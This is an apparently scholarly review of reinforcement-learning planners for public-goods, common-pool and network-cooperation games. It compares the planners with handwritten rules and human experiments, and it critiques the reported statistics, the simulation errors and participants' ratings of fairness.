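An imitation network has learned that contributions start at around half and then decline, and it may well predict the same decline. Players who follow the copying formula will move towards contributing, because contributors now earn more, but only if someone still contributes. Payoff maximisers will learn to contribute everything. Tacchetti and colleagues report that people under such a mechanism quickly learn to do the same, so here the payoff maximisers give the best forecast. Under equal shares their forecast is poor, because fully trained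 maximisers, unlike people, contribute nothing from the first round.

A designer can make payoff maximisers behave more like people by adding other motives to what they maximise. *Social preferences in the public goods game* combines several motives in a weighted utility function and reports that reinforcement learners with these utilities reproduced human behaviour in a public goods game under three punishment settings. The right weights are hard to find. For example, a generous person and a selfish one would both contribute everything when each coin returns 1.6 to the contributor, so this choice doesn't show which type a player is. Only the generous person would keep contributing under equal shares, but the data contain no games with that rule.

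Tacchetti and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate people can't predict a group's jump from one equilibrium to another. They give the example of telephones, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. A network that imitated people from before the jump would keep predicting slow growth.

### Predicting behaviour under an untried mechanism

The usual procedure is therefore circular. Researchers need accurate virtual players to train a good mechanism, but they can only observe how people behave under that mechanism once it exists. *HCMD-zero* (human-centred mechanism design from zero) deals with this by repeatedly training a mechanism and observing how people behave under it.

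In the first cycle, people played two games under the same untrained mechanism and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play, which still gave the vote model some evidence of what they liked. Balaguer and colleagues fitted virtual players to these games and trained the planner against them, with a copy of the planner as its rival for votes. New participants then played under the improved planner, and the researchers refitted the virtual players to all the games so far before starting the next cycle. Between 42 and 101 groups took part in each of the seven cycles.

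Refitting the virtual players seems to have been necessary. Those fitted after the second cycle predicted contributions in the fourth about 23% less accurately than those fitted after the fourth, and those fitted after the third did about 14% worse. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to changes in how people behaved as the mechanism changed. That is plausible, but the percentages overstate how much behaviour changed, because later models also had more data, and the fourth-cycle model was larger and had trained on some of the games it was predicting.

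Another reason to refit is that the paper doesn't list payouts among the contribution network's inputs. If the list is complete, virtual players' contributions won't respond to a change in how the planner divides the fund until the network is refitted to data from people who have played under the new division.

To decide when to stop training, the researchers let planners from different cycles compete for the votes of the latest virtual players. Later planners kept winning, but by shrinking margins, until the seventh cycle brought almost no gain. By then the planner punished free riding more severely. When the richest player contributed nothing and the others each contributed 2 of their 8 coins, the fourth-cycle planner gave the richest player 17% of the fund, while the seventh-cycle planner gave 6.1%.

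New participants then compared the final planner with a handwritten rule called liberal egalitarian, which pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they contribute. The planner won 54.3% of the votes, just short of conventional statistical significance (p < 0.06), and contributions were about the same under both. Tacchetti and colleagues later described the mechanism as more popular than strong baselines, a stronger claim than this result supports. The procedure's efficiency is better supported, since it arrived at a policy similar to that of Koster and colleagues with about a quarter as many human games and without a handwritten mechanism to train against.

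Training a policy with real people requires them to play under unfinished versions of it. This does little harm in a game played for a few dollars, but a system for paying out welfare benefits should not start with a random mechanism. Balaguer and colleagues suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance, for example by starting with a planner already trained on simulated data.

### When players learn from the planner

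The virtual players described so far had fixed parameters while the planner trained. If the players and planner learn at the same time, as in *The AI Economist*, training can become unstable. Training is also harder because a payment for cooperating doesn't raise the group's earnings from the game until players have learned from it, so a planner that optimizes only current earnings gains nothing by paying.

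Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, solved this by making the planner look one learning step ahead. Let θᵢ be the number that sets how likely player *i* is to cooperate, Vᵢ the player's expected payoff from the game, and Pᵢ what the player expects to receive from the planner, which is negative for fines. Each player learns by moving θᵢ in the direction that raises Vᵢ + Pᵢ:

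Δθᵢ = η ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Pᵢ),

where η is the size of the step. The planner chooses its payments to maximise the players' total payoff from the game after this step, V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Payments don't count towards V, so the planner can't raise its score by handing out money. It has to change what the players learn to do.

The experiments used three two-player dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the pair game in the first section. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will defect. Both players began with a 25% chance of cooperating. The table gives the chance that both cooperated after 4,000 games, averaged over ten runs.

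| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 games after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only move money between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates payoffs from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation continued after the planner stopped intervening only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players needed help only to reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players went back to defecting. The 69.2% average for Stag Hunt is misleading because the standard deviation was 45 points, which would result if seven runs had reached about 99% and the other three had stayed near zero.

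This planner, mentioned in the first section, switched from rewards to fines because it had a small incentive to keep both low. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 unit, so a reward or a fine of 1.1 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. As the cooperation rate rises from 25% to 99%, the average reward per player per game rises from 0.275 to about 1.09, while the average fine falls from 0.825 to 0.011. By the end, the planner was using fines to keep the players cooperating and almost never had to impose them.

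Baumann and colleagues gave the planner direct access to the players' parameters, which no one has for human players. Even the planner in the last row, which did much worse in two of the games, estimated only the payoffs and knew how the players would learn. The results show that the method works on simple learners, but they don't indicate how much cooperation it would produce among humans.

A planner can also look more than one step ahead. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used two nested training loops. In the inner loop, new players start with random behaviour and learn for a fixed number of steps while the planner's policy stays the same. The outer loop adds up the planner's reward over those steps, changes the planner's policy slightly to increase the total, and starts again with new players. The planner's total reward therefore depends on how quickly players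 learn as well as on how they behave at the end. Over ten steps, a policy that produces a welfare of 80 at every step scores 800, while one that produces 50 for eight steps and 100 for the last two scores 600.

When the researchers could calculate how each change in policy would affect the players' learning, they used that calculation directly. When they couldn't, they ran the inner loop 256 times with slightly different policies and moved the policy towards those that scored well. This second method works without knowledge of the players' inner workings, but it takes a lot of simulation. For a two-player game, 10,000 outer steps, each with 256 runs of 50 inner steps, come to 128 million learning steps.

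*The Good Shepherd* tested the method on 12 two-player games in which the learned policy was one of the players and maximised its own return. It did as well as the best alternative strategy in 11 games and better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is evidence that a policy can steer how others learn, but the others needn't benefit. In a separate game about dividing a fund, the policy was a planner that maximised the players' average payoff. It beat equal division, random division and two kinds of proportional division, both with simulated players and with 236 groups of people. The human result needs some caution because random choices replaced those of anyone who dropped out, and these made up 39% of all responses. Balaguer and colleagues removed them from the analysis, but many of the remaining participants had still been reacting partly to random play.

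*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a way for a planner to steer a learner that it doesn't understand in advance. The planner first experiments to find out which payments change the learner's choices, and then uses those payments to raise welfare. Helou proves that the average loss of welfare shrinks towards zero over time if the learner explores and eventually chooses nearly as well as it could. The proof concerns a single learner, so it doesn't cover a group whose members also react to one another.

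### How a planner exploits errors in its virtual players

Training rewards any policy that scores well with the virtual players, even if it does so only because they behave differently from humans. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and a shared fund multiplies contributions by 1.6, so the total payoff is 40 + 0.6 × total contributions. The planner can fine anyone who gives less than half their coins, and it returns the fines to the group. In the human games, fines of 0, 1, 2 and 3 coins produced total contributions of 16, 18, 20 and 22. A virtual group fitted to these games contributes 16 + 2 × fine.

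The planner will choose the largest fine available. At 10 coins, the virtual group contributes 36 coins and earns 61.6. But suppose real people find a fine of 10 coins outrageous and contribute only 8 in total. They then earn 44.8, less than the 53.2 they earned with a fine of 3. Total payoff was a reasonable objective, and the virtual players matched every game in the data. The policy is still bad, because training led the planner to choose a fine that none of those games had tested.

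Simulation errors can mislead a planner even within the range of the data. Suppose that 100 policies would each actually give a group 50 units, and that the simulation's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 units. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 62.5 units. With 10,000 policies, it will appear to be worth about 69. A high score in simulation therefore partly reflects how many policies the planner tried, and trying more makes the best one fall further short of its estimate.

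Balaguer and colleagues limited the problem in *HCMD-zero* by stopping training after 2,000 updates in every cycle but the last, so that the planner wouldn't move too far from the mechanisms under which people had played. Smaller steps mean more cycles, and each cycle costs money. A designer can also restrict what the planner observes. The planner in *HCMD-zero* received only the current round's endowments and contributions, so it couldn't reserve generous payouts for the rounds just before the vote, even if the virtual voters gave those rounds too much weight.

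### Participants who know that their play is training data

So far the errors in virtual players have been accidental, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may try to influence a planner if they know their behaviour will train it. Suppose the planner currently returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. A rich player who deliberately withholds 5 coins in each of ten rounds loses 30 coins. Rich virtual players modelled on this behaviour will then contribute little unless they get more in return. If the planner trained on them gives rich players one extra coin a round, the player will have recovered the loss after 30 rounds.

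Crowd workers who play once have little reason to fake their behaviour to influence the policy, because they won't live under it. The members of a housing cooperative or the drivers on a delivery platform might. One person among hundreds would barely change a fitted model, but an organised group could, and so could a few people in an unusual position, such as the only rich player in each group. More data doesn't help if it comes from the same people with the same purpose. Testing the finished planner may not help either, because participants can keep pretending during the test.

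Tacchetti and colleagues add that a finished mechanism may be open to exploitation. Someone could train an artificial participant to disrupt it, and good results with virtual players or cooperative volunteers would not rule that out.

### Simulations without people

Koster and colleagues' 2025 common-pool study trained its planner on virtual players and then tested it with real ones. Two studies from 2026 use only simulated players, which lets them examine larger and more complicated groups.

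Oin and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people. Each person has a pool, and cooperators contribute to their own pool and to those of their neighbours. A planner divides each pool after it has grown, and is rewarded according to the average amount that people hold. Players follow the Fermi rule, and anyone who becomes too poor can't cooperate. Equal division led to almost no cooperation. Dividing in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at around 50%, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.65 because people who had once defected became too poor to cooperate again. On networks with a few highly connected people, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, although its reward didn't include equality.

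When the planner started from scratch, none of eight training runs succeeded, and cooperation averaged 5%. Early mistakes drove the group into poverty, where the planner had little chance to learn anything useful. Seven of eight runs succeeded when the planner began by imitating three handwritten rules, one of which came from Koster and colleagues' common-pool study.

The planner's success also depended on its training conditions. It had trained on a fixed set of networks for 200 steps at a time. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, cooperation eventually declined in two of the four types of network, and inequality rose. Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a simpler rule that mixes equal division, proportional division and leaving the pool with its owner. The mix depends on how many neighbours the owner has and how rich they are. This rule kept cooperation high in all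 four types, so simplifying the policy seems to have removed some of what it had learned specifically about its training networks. But the players followed the same copying formula in every test, and Oin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the rule would work with people.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates the users of a social network with language models instead of formulas. Each simulated user has a profile and a memory, writes posts, and decides whom to follow. The team trained a small language model on real Twitter data, first to reproduce what users did and then to prefer the real action over alternatives the model had generated. A planner chooses which posts to show to which users. One version of the planner earns a reward when users with opposing views interact, and loses some of it when replies are toxic. Another limits how widely users'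 posts spread, and earns a reward when fewer users believe misinformation.

In the simulation, the first planner raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the second planner, misinformation reached 24% of users, compared with 40% without intervention and 26% with a much simpler learning method.

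Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so they might respond more sensibly to an unfamiliar intervention than a network trained on only a few hundred games. The evidence that they do is thin. The simulated users chose the same type of action as the real ones 66% of the time. The same model without the extra training did so 61% of the time, and the results varied by about 20 points or more around each average. To check opinions across the whole society, Huang and colleagues gave the simulated users news about the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States in 2022, and average opinion moved as they expected. They didn't compare this shift with opinion polls, and the underlying model dates from 2024, so its training data may include reports of the real reaction.

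Simulations like these can expose a bad policy with little effort, since a rule that impoverishes even simple players is suspect. They can also show that a training method finds good policies when the simulated world is accurate. But they can't establish that an intervention would help people if the benefit depends on a response that the researchers built in or the language model supplied. In *PolicySim*, that response is how users treat opponents whose posts the planner shows them. The simulated users run on a type of language model that developers train to be helpful and polite, and this training may explain some of the fall in toxicity.

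## Total payoff as the objective: allocating a common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used 4,952 online participants to train and test a planner whose objective was total payoff. The planner's reward did not depend on how equally the players shared that total or on what they thought of the planner.

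### The pool and the dilemma

The pool starts with 200 units and can never hold more. In each round, the planner hands out some or all of it to four players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, so a pool of R units becomes

min(200, R − total handed out + 1.4 × total returned).

A pool that falls to zero can't recover. The published paper writes the multiplier as 1 + r, with r = 0.4. An earlier preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), gives the same formula with r = 1.4, which would multiply returns by 2.4. This is an error, since the preprint's sample round uses a multiplier of 1.4.

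Suppose the planner hands out all 200 units. The pool refills completely if the players return 142.9 units, because 142.9 × 1.4 = 200. They can keep the other 57.1 units (28.6%) every round, for a total of 2,286 units over 40 rounds. If they instead keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game is effectively over. Refilling the pool earns them more than that by the fourth round.

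But each player decides alone. If everyone gets an equal share of the pool, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to it but gets only a quarter of that, 0.35 units, in the next round. Suppose one player keeps his whole share while the other three go on returning 71.4% of theirs. The pool then shrinks by a quarter each round, and the free rider collects 50 units, then 37.5, then 28.1. For the first 13 rounds, his total is higher than if he had cooperated. After 40 rounds he has about 200 units instead of 571, so free riding was a mistake if the others would have cooperated throughout. But he can't know that they would, and a selfish player's best strategy depends on what he assumes about the others.

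### Equal, mixed and proportional shares

The researchers compared the planner with three handwritten mechanisms, all of which hand out the whole pool. After an equal first round, each gives player *i*

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (what *i* returned last round / what everyone returned last round).

With w = 1 the shares are equal, with w = 0 they are proportional to the last returns, and with w = 0.5 they are a mixture. In the preprint's sample round, each player receives 50 units, and the four return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool falls from 200 to 42 × 1.4 = 58.8 units, which the three mechanisms would divide as follows:

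| | Returned last round | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Player 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Equal shares encourage free riding because players 2 and 3 kept everything and still receive as much as player 4. Proportional shares remove that incentive, but they shut out players 2 and 3 permanently. These players now have nothing to return, so they will receive nothing in any later round. The unforgiving strategy in the pair game likewise never cooperates again with a player who has defected.

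Proportional shares can also push out someone who returns most of what he gets. If one player returns 60% every round and the others return 80%, his share of the pool falls from 25% to less than 2% by round 11. By round 16 he receives less than one unit. Since players can return only whole units, he can't return anything and is permanently excluded.

### The first experiment

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of the three mechanisms and 40 under the planner. Koster and colleagues had trained the planner on virtual players that imitated people from 537 earlier games.

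| | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of total payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

The planner's 55% probably refers to all 40 games, since 55% of 40 is exactly 22. The paper's wording suggests a share of only the games that lasted, but that would be 14.3 games.

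Groups under the planner kept about 150% more than groups under proportional shares, the best of the three handwritten mechanisms. The amounts varied widely between groups. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen planner group would earn more than a randomly chosen proportional-shares group about 71% of the time.

The Gini coefficients under equal and mixed shares are low because most of those pools were depleted and everyone ended up with similarly little. Proportional shares sustained the pool about as long as the planner did, but they did it by excluding players until, in many games, only one was left to maintain it. Perolat and colleagues' simulated apple collectors also preserved their resource by excluding others.

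Koster and colleagues discarded games in which any player dropped out, about 10% of the total. If players were more likely to drop out after a mechanism had cut them off, discarding those games would make mechanisms that cut players off look better than they were.

### What the planner learned

The planner observes the size of the pool and each player's last share and return. It also has a memory of earlier rounds, and a version without this memory did slightly worse. The network treats players interchangeably, so it has to begin with equal shares, and two players with the same history always receive the same amount.

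When a player returned little or nothing, the planner typically cut that player off for one to five rounds and then made a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this with generous tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated two-player dilemmas that punishes defection but is quick to forgive. The more generous offer lets the player start returning units again, which is impossible under proportional shares.

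The planner also made more equal offers when the pool was fuller. To check that it was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false readings of that size in simulated games. Its offers were about as unequal as those under proportional shares when the readings were a tenth of the true size, and became more equal when the readings were inflated.

Under proportional shares, a player's offer depends entirely on what that player returned in the previous round, while the planner's offers were most closely related to returns in the same round. Koster and colleagues conclude that the planner coaxes players into returning units by making generous offers first. But part of the relationship between offers and same-round returns is automatic, because players can't return more than they receive. The evidence for coaxing is therefore weaker than the evidence for brief exclusion.

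### Why payoffs became more equal

A planner that maximizes total payoff has no direct reason to include everyone. One player who receives all 200 units can return 142.9 and keep 57.1, the same total as four players keeping 14.3 each. The planner's reason to spread the pool came from the 200-unit limit and the way people behaved.

Suppose three players return 75% of whatever they receive and a fourth returns 60%. With a full pool, a planner that excludes the fourth player gives the others 66.7 units each. They keep 50 units in total and return 150, which grow to 210. The pool can hold only 200, so 10 units are lost. If the planner instead gives the fourth player 47.6 units and the others 50.8 each, the returns refill the pool exactly and the players keep 57.1 units in total. Including the less cooperative player raises the total kept by 7.1 units a round, because he keeps units that would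 otherwise be lost.

The calculation changes when the pool holds only 100 units. It grows to 105 if the three more cooperative players share it, but stays just below 100 if all four share it equally. A planner that maximises the total over many rounds therefore has a reason to be strict when the pool is low and generous when it is full, and this planner learned to do roughly that.

Simulated games in Koster and colleagues' preprint fit this explanation. Players left alone with the pool tended to return more than it needed. When all four players were active under the planner, they returned close to the ideal 71.4% on average.

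Among the human games that lasted all 40 rounds, higher total payoffs went with lower Gini coefficients under the planner (a correlation of −0.5), but with higher ones under proportional shares (0.69). The planner correlation doesn't prove that equality raised the totals, because a group of reliable cooperators would produce both. Among planner games in which the pool ran out early, higher totals went with more inequality.

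The planner would have less reason to include everyone if the pool had no upper limit, since no returns would be wasted, or if some players were more productive than others. Suppose one player's returns grew by 80% instead of 40%. Given the whole pool, that player could refill it by returning 111.1 units and keep 88.9, more than the 57.1 that four ordinary players could keep between them. Rewarding the planner for the total would then favour giving that player everything. Equality was a by-product in Koster and colleagues' game, where everyone's returns grew at the same rate, so a designer who needs equality can't rely on maximising the total to produce it.

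### A simple rule based on the planner

The planner's policy is hard to explain, so the researchers looked for a rule that would do much the same. They kept the formula for the handwritten mechanisms but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

They tried a wide range of values for k on the virtual players and chose the one that gave the highest total payoff, which was 22. With so high an exponent, shares are nearly proportional until the pool is almost full:

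| Units in the pool | w | Share of a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

The rule uses only the previous round and has no provision for forgiveness, but the exclusions it produces are still brief. Suppose a player is cut off when the pool holds 150 units, and the others return 80% of what they get. The pool grows to 168, then 188, then 200, so the excluded player is back to a full share after three rounds. Lower exponents did worse in simulation because players returned while the pool was still small and received too little to participate properly.

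In the second experiment, 40 groups played under the rule, 40 under the planner and 40 under proportional shares. The rule and the planner both produced higher total payoffs than proportional shares and didn't differ significantly from each other. The rule also had a lower Gini coefficient than either alternative. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that the rule would do about as well as the planner, although the virtual players' training data contained no games played under it. A one-line formula therefore seems to capture most of what made the planner successful.

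A rule based only on the size of the pool may not be enough when people occupy different positions in a network. Oin and colleagues derived a rule for uneven networks that protected people with few neighbours from running out of resources, rewarded contributions from those with a moderate number, and kept resources from piling up with the best-connected.

### The retrained planner

The researchers then fitted new virtual players to 990 games, including games played under the planner and the simple rule, and trained a second planner on these players. The third experiment compared this planner with the rule, using 80 groups for each.

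The retrained planner produced a modestly higher total payoff than the rule (p < 0.05) but a much higher Gini coefficient (p < 0.001). The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group under the planner earned more than one under the rule about 61% of the time and had less equal payoffs about 76% of the time.

Further simulations suggest that this trade-off is real. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward and gradually increased its weight, both the Gini coefficient and total payoff fell. Equality had helped the first planner outperform proportional shares, but beyond some point more equality reduced total payoff, so a planner rewarded only for the total had no incentive to distribute payoffs more equally.

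The fourth experiment tested whether the planner's advantage would last as players gained experience. Forty groups played three games in a row under the retrained planner, and another 40 did so under proportional shares. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. The instructions for the groups under proportional shares also explained that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of what they received.

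The planner's groups earned more than the proportional groups in all three games, and the gap widened. The chance that a randomly chosen planner group out-earned a randomly chosen proportional group was about 64% in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Total payoff rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional shares, even though the players in the proportional groups knew how to sustain the pool. This is good evidence that the planner's advantage doesn't depend on players being inexperienced. But the experiment didn't include the simple rule, so groups under that rule may improve with experience just as much.

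### Why players preferred the simple rule

After the second and third experiments, participants said how far they agreed with eight statements about the mechanism they had played under, for instance that it was fair, that it was easy to understand, and that they would like to play with it again. The simple rule got better ratings than the planner, even though the planner produced a higher total payoff in the third experiment.

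Each group played under only one mechanism, so no participant chose between the two. The researchers compared average ratings across groups and found that people who had played under the rule were happier with it than other people were with the planner.

Players also received different explanations of the two mechanisms. Participants under the rule read that it would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Participants under the planner read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues write that they deliberately made this explanation less informative. The different explanations probably account for some of the difference in how easy players found the mechanisms to understand. They may also have affected the fairness ratings, because a player who reads this about the planner and then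 gets nothing for three rounds has some reason to feel cheated.

The planner may also have seemed less fair because it sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple rule tended not to do. This may have raised the total in ways the network had learned, but to those players it would look like punishment for cooperating.

Self-interest could also explain part of the preference. A smaller total can leave most players better off if it is divided more equally, as in outcome C compared with outcome B in the earlier table of welfare measures. Players who earned more for this reason would be right to prefer the rule even if they fully understood both mechanisms and didn't care about fairness.

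To separate these explanations, researchers could give some groups an equally vague description of the rule and others a description of the planner's exclusions and readmissions. If the ratings evened out, the original difference would have come from the wording. The rule would still have the advantage that its description is complete, while any short description of the planner leaves out part of what the network does. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that transparency and interpretability give social policies legitimacy, and that deep networks offer only weak guarantees of either.

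Total payoff reflects none of these concerns. If a policy earns one unit more but nobody understands it, training will still favour that policy. A penalty for inequality would solve only part of the problem, since a planner that made payoffs more equal could be just as hard to understand. The researchers' own procedure suggests training a planner on total payoff to find out what works, then writing a rule that captures most of what works and using that rule instead of the planner. In the third experiment, this would have meant giving up some money for more equal payoffs and a mechanism that players rated more highly.

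It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond this game. All participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the researchers collected no information about their age, sex or background. Players also couldn't take freely from the pool, whereas people who share a fishery or a forest often can. They could only decide what to do with the share the planner gave them, so the planner could stop a free rider by giving him nothing.

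## Rewiring a network to sustain cooperation

The common-pool planner controlled the money. In many groups nobody does, but someone can influence who deals with whom, as a manager does when forming teams or a social network does when suggesting contacts. McKee and colleagues trained a planner to do this in a network version of the pair game.

Each player is linked to some of the others and chooses each round whether to cooperate with all of them or none of them. For every link, a cooperator gives up 0.05 and the linked player receives 0.10. A player who wants to stop helping one defector therefore has to stop helping everyone, unless the link to that defector can be broken.

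### Earlier experiments with changing links

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) studied what happens when people can choose their neighbours. The Harvard Gazette (2011) reported that nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30. Cooperation stayed high when participants could change their links often. They tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

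Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether outside help in choosing links could do more to sustain cooperation. Each group had 16 people in a network with about 30% of the possible links. Most conditions added 16 bots, simple programs each linked to one person. In every round, the software picked 5% of the pairs of people at random and let one member of each pair make or break the link between them. In three conditions, each bot also offered its neighbour one extra link change. The table gives average cooperation in the first and last of 30 rounds, with eight groups per condition.

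| What the bots offered | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Making or breaking a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Making a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Breaking a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

These bots always cooperated, but other bots that did the same without offering any changes to the network failed to stop the decline in cooperation, as did bots that played tit-for-tat. Offers to break links with defectors still worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

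The researchers' analysis of individual choices suggests why breaking links helped and making them didn't. People were less likely to cooperate the more neighbours they had, and more likely the more of those neighbours cooperated. Losing a defecting neighbour therefore made cooperation more likely. Gaining a cooperating neighbour changed little, because the effect of having one more neighbour roughly cancelled out the benefit of that neighbour's cooperation. But when a defector gained a cooperating neighbour, that cooperator had one more defector to support.

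When bots helped people drop defectors, cooperators formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. This fits the usual explanation that rewiring works because excluding defectors protects cooperators and makes defection unprofitable.

### The learned planner and its rivals

McKee and colleagues also used groups of 16. Participants had to pass a test on the rules. They played 15 rounds for real money and earned an average of $11.79 for about 26 minutes. They could reject any of the planner's recommendations to make or break a link.

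The researchers set out to maximise cooperation, but they rewarded the planner for a combination of the players' capital (their accumulated money) and a score for the quality of its recommendations. The experiment therefore can't show what a planner rewarded only for capital would have learned.

The planner trained on virtual players that followed a short formula. After the first round, each cooperated with probability

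1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*s* + β₂*n* + β₃*q* + θ))),

where *s* is the number of neighbours, *n* the number who had just cooperated, *q* the share who had just cooperated, and θ the player's own disposition to cooperate, which the simulation drew at random. Virtual players accepted a recommendation with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on whether it was to make or break a link and whether the other person had just cooperated. They took no account of their own earnings, and they couldn't work out what the planner was doing.

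The researchers compared the learned planner with three alternatives. In static networks, links never changed. The random planner recommended changing a random 30% of the possible links each round, as in Rand and colleagues' study. The clustering planner followed Shirado and Christakis. It first recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors, then forming links between cooperators, and it also recommended changes to a random 5% of the possible links.

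| | Groups | Participants | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across the four conditions and rose only under the learned planner. Groups under that planner also accumulated much more money than the others and had very little inequality.

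The learned planner's advantage over the clustering planner is statistically clear, but clustering did much better in the study it came from. In that earlier study, breaking links with defectors raised cooperation to 79.4%, slightly above the learned planner's 77.7%. Random rewiring also held cooperation steady there, while cooperation declined under McKee and colleagues' random planner. The earlier games were twice as long, included bots that always cooperated, and had different rules for changing links, so these figures don't show which strategy is better in general. They do suggest that the details of an experiment can matter as much as the strategy.

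The virtual players' parameters came from the three comparison conditions, so those groups had played before the learned planner existed. The researchers therefore couldn't have randomly assigned people between the learned planner and the comparison conditions. A change in who signed up could have contributed to the difference, but only a large change could explain a gap of 16 points. Later groups, described below, also make this explanation unlikely, because their cooperation rose or fell depending on how the planner treated defectors.

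### Small neighbourhoods for defectors

The learned planner's recommendations depended heavily on what the two people concerned had just done. The table shows how often it recommended a change when it had the chance.

| Last choices | Make a missing link | Break an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

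The figures for mixed pairs don't show how the planner's behavior changed during the game. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds, but only 0.9 in the last four, when the planner was also much more likely to break such links.

The resulting network had a well-connected core and a sparser periphery. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core on average, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. The clustering planner, by contrast, tended to leave defectors connected to other defectors.

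Shirado and Christakis' analysis suggests why the learned planner's approach could work. People in their experiment were most likely to cooperate when they had few neighbours and most of those neighbours cooperated, and the learned planner puts defectors in this position. Having few neighbours also lowers the immediate cost of switching to cooperation. A person with four neighbours pays 0.20 to cooperate for a round, while a person with twelve pays 0.60.

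The learned planner succeeded by linking defectors to cooperators, whereas bots that offered links to cooperators had caused a collapse. The difference is that the bots only offered new links. They didn't help cooperators get away from defectors or keep defectors' neighbourhoods small. The planner broke up pairs of defectors and, as the game went on, protected cooperators from defectors who hadn't changed.

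### Defecting still paid more

Defectors' average earnings fell under the clustering planner until they had little advantage over cooperators. Under the learned planner, the average defector always earned at least as much as the average cooperator.

Defectors can earn more than cooperators even when they have far fewer links. Suppose that in one round a defector has four neighbours who all cooperate, and a cooperator has ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate. The defector earns 0.40. The cooperator receives 0.80 but pays 0.50, and so earns 0.30.

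McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term calculation explains only part of what participants did, and suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform also played a role. That seems plausible, but a longer-term calculation could have favoured cooperation too. By the last round, cooperators had about six more links than defectors on average. If the defector with four neighbours starts to cooperate, her earnings fall from 0.40 to 0.20. If the planner then gives her six more neighbours and all ten cooperate, she earns 0.50. If only nine of the ten cooperate, she earns 0.40, the same as when she defected.

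It is unclear whether participants noticed that cooperators gained links. Researchers could find out by telling some groups how the planner treats cooperators and defectors. If people cooperate mainly to gain future links, telling them should raise cooperation from the start. But it could also lower cooperation if people learned that the planner wouldn't cut defectors off completely.

The earnings gap also raises a question of fairness that a low Gini coefficient doesn't settle. People who cooperate throughout give up earnings because the planner is patient with everyone else. They might accept this if it makes the whole group richer, but might also think that someone who contributes nothing shouldn't do as well as they do.

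### A rule that did as well

As in the common-pool study, the researchers turned what the neural network had learned into a simple rule. Their "encouragement" planner uses only the two people's last choices and the round number to decide whether to recommend a change. If a cooperator and a defector are already linked, the probability that it recommends breaking the link is 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last.

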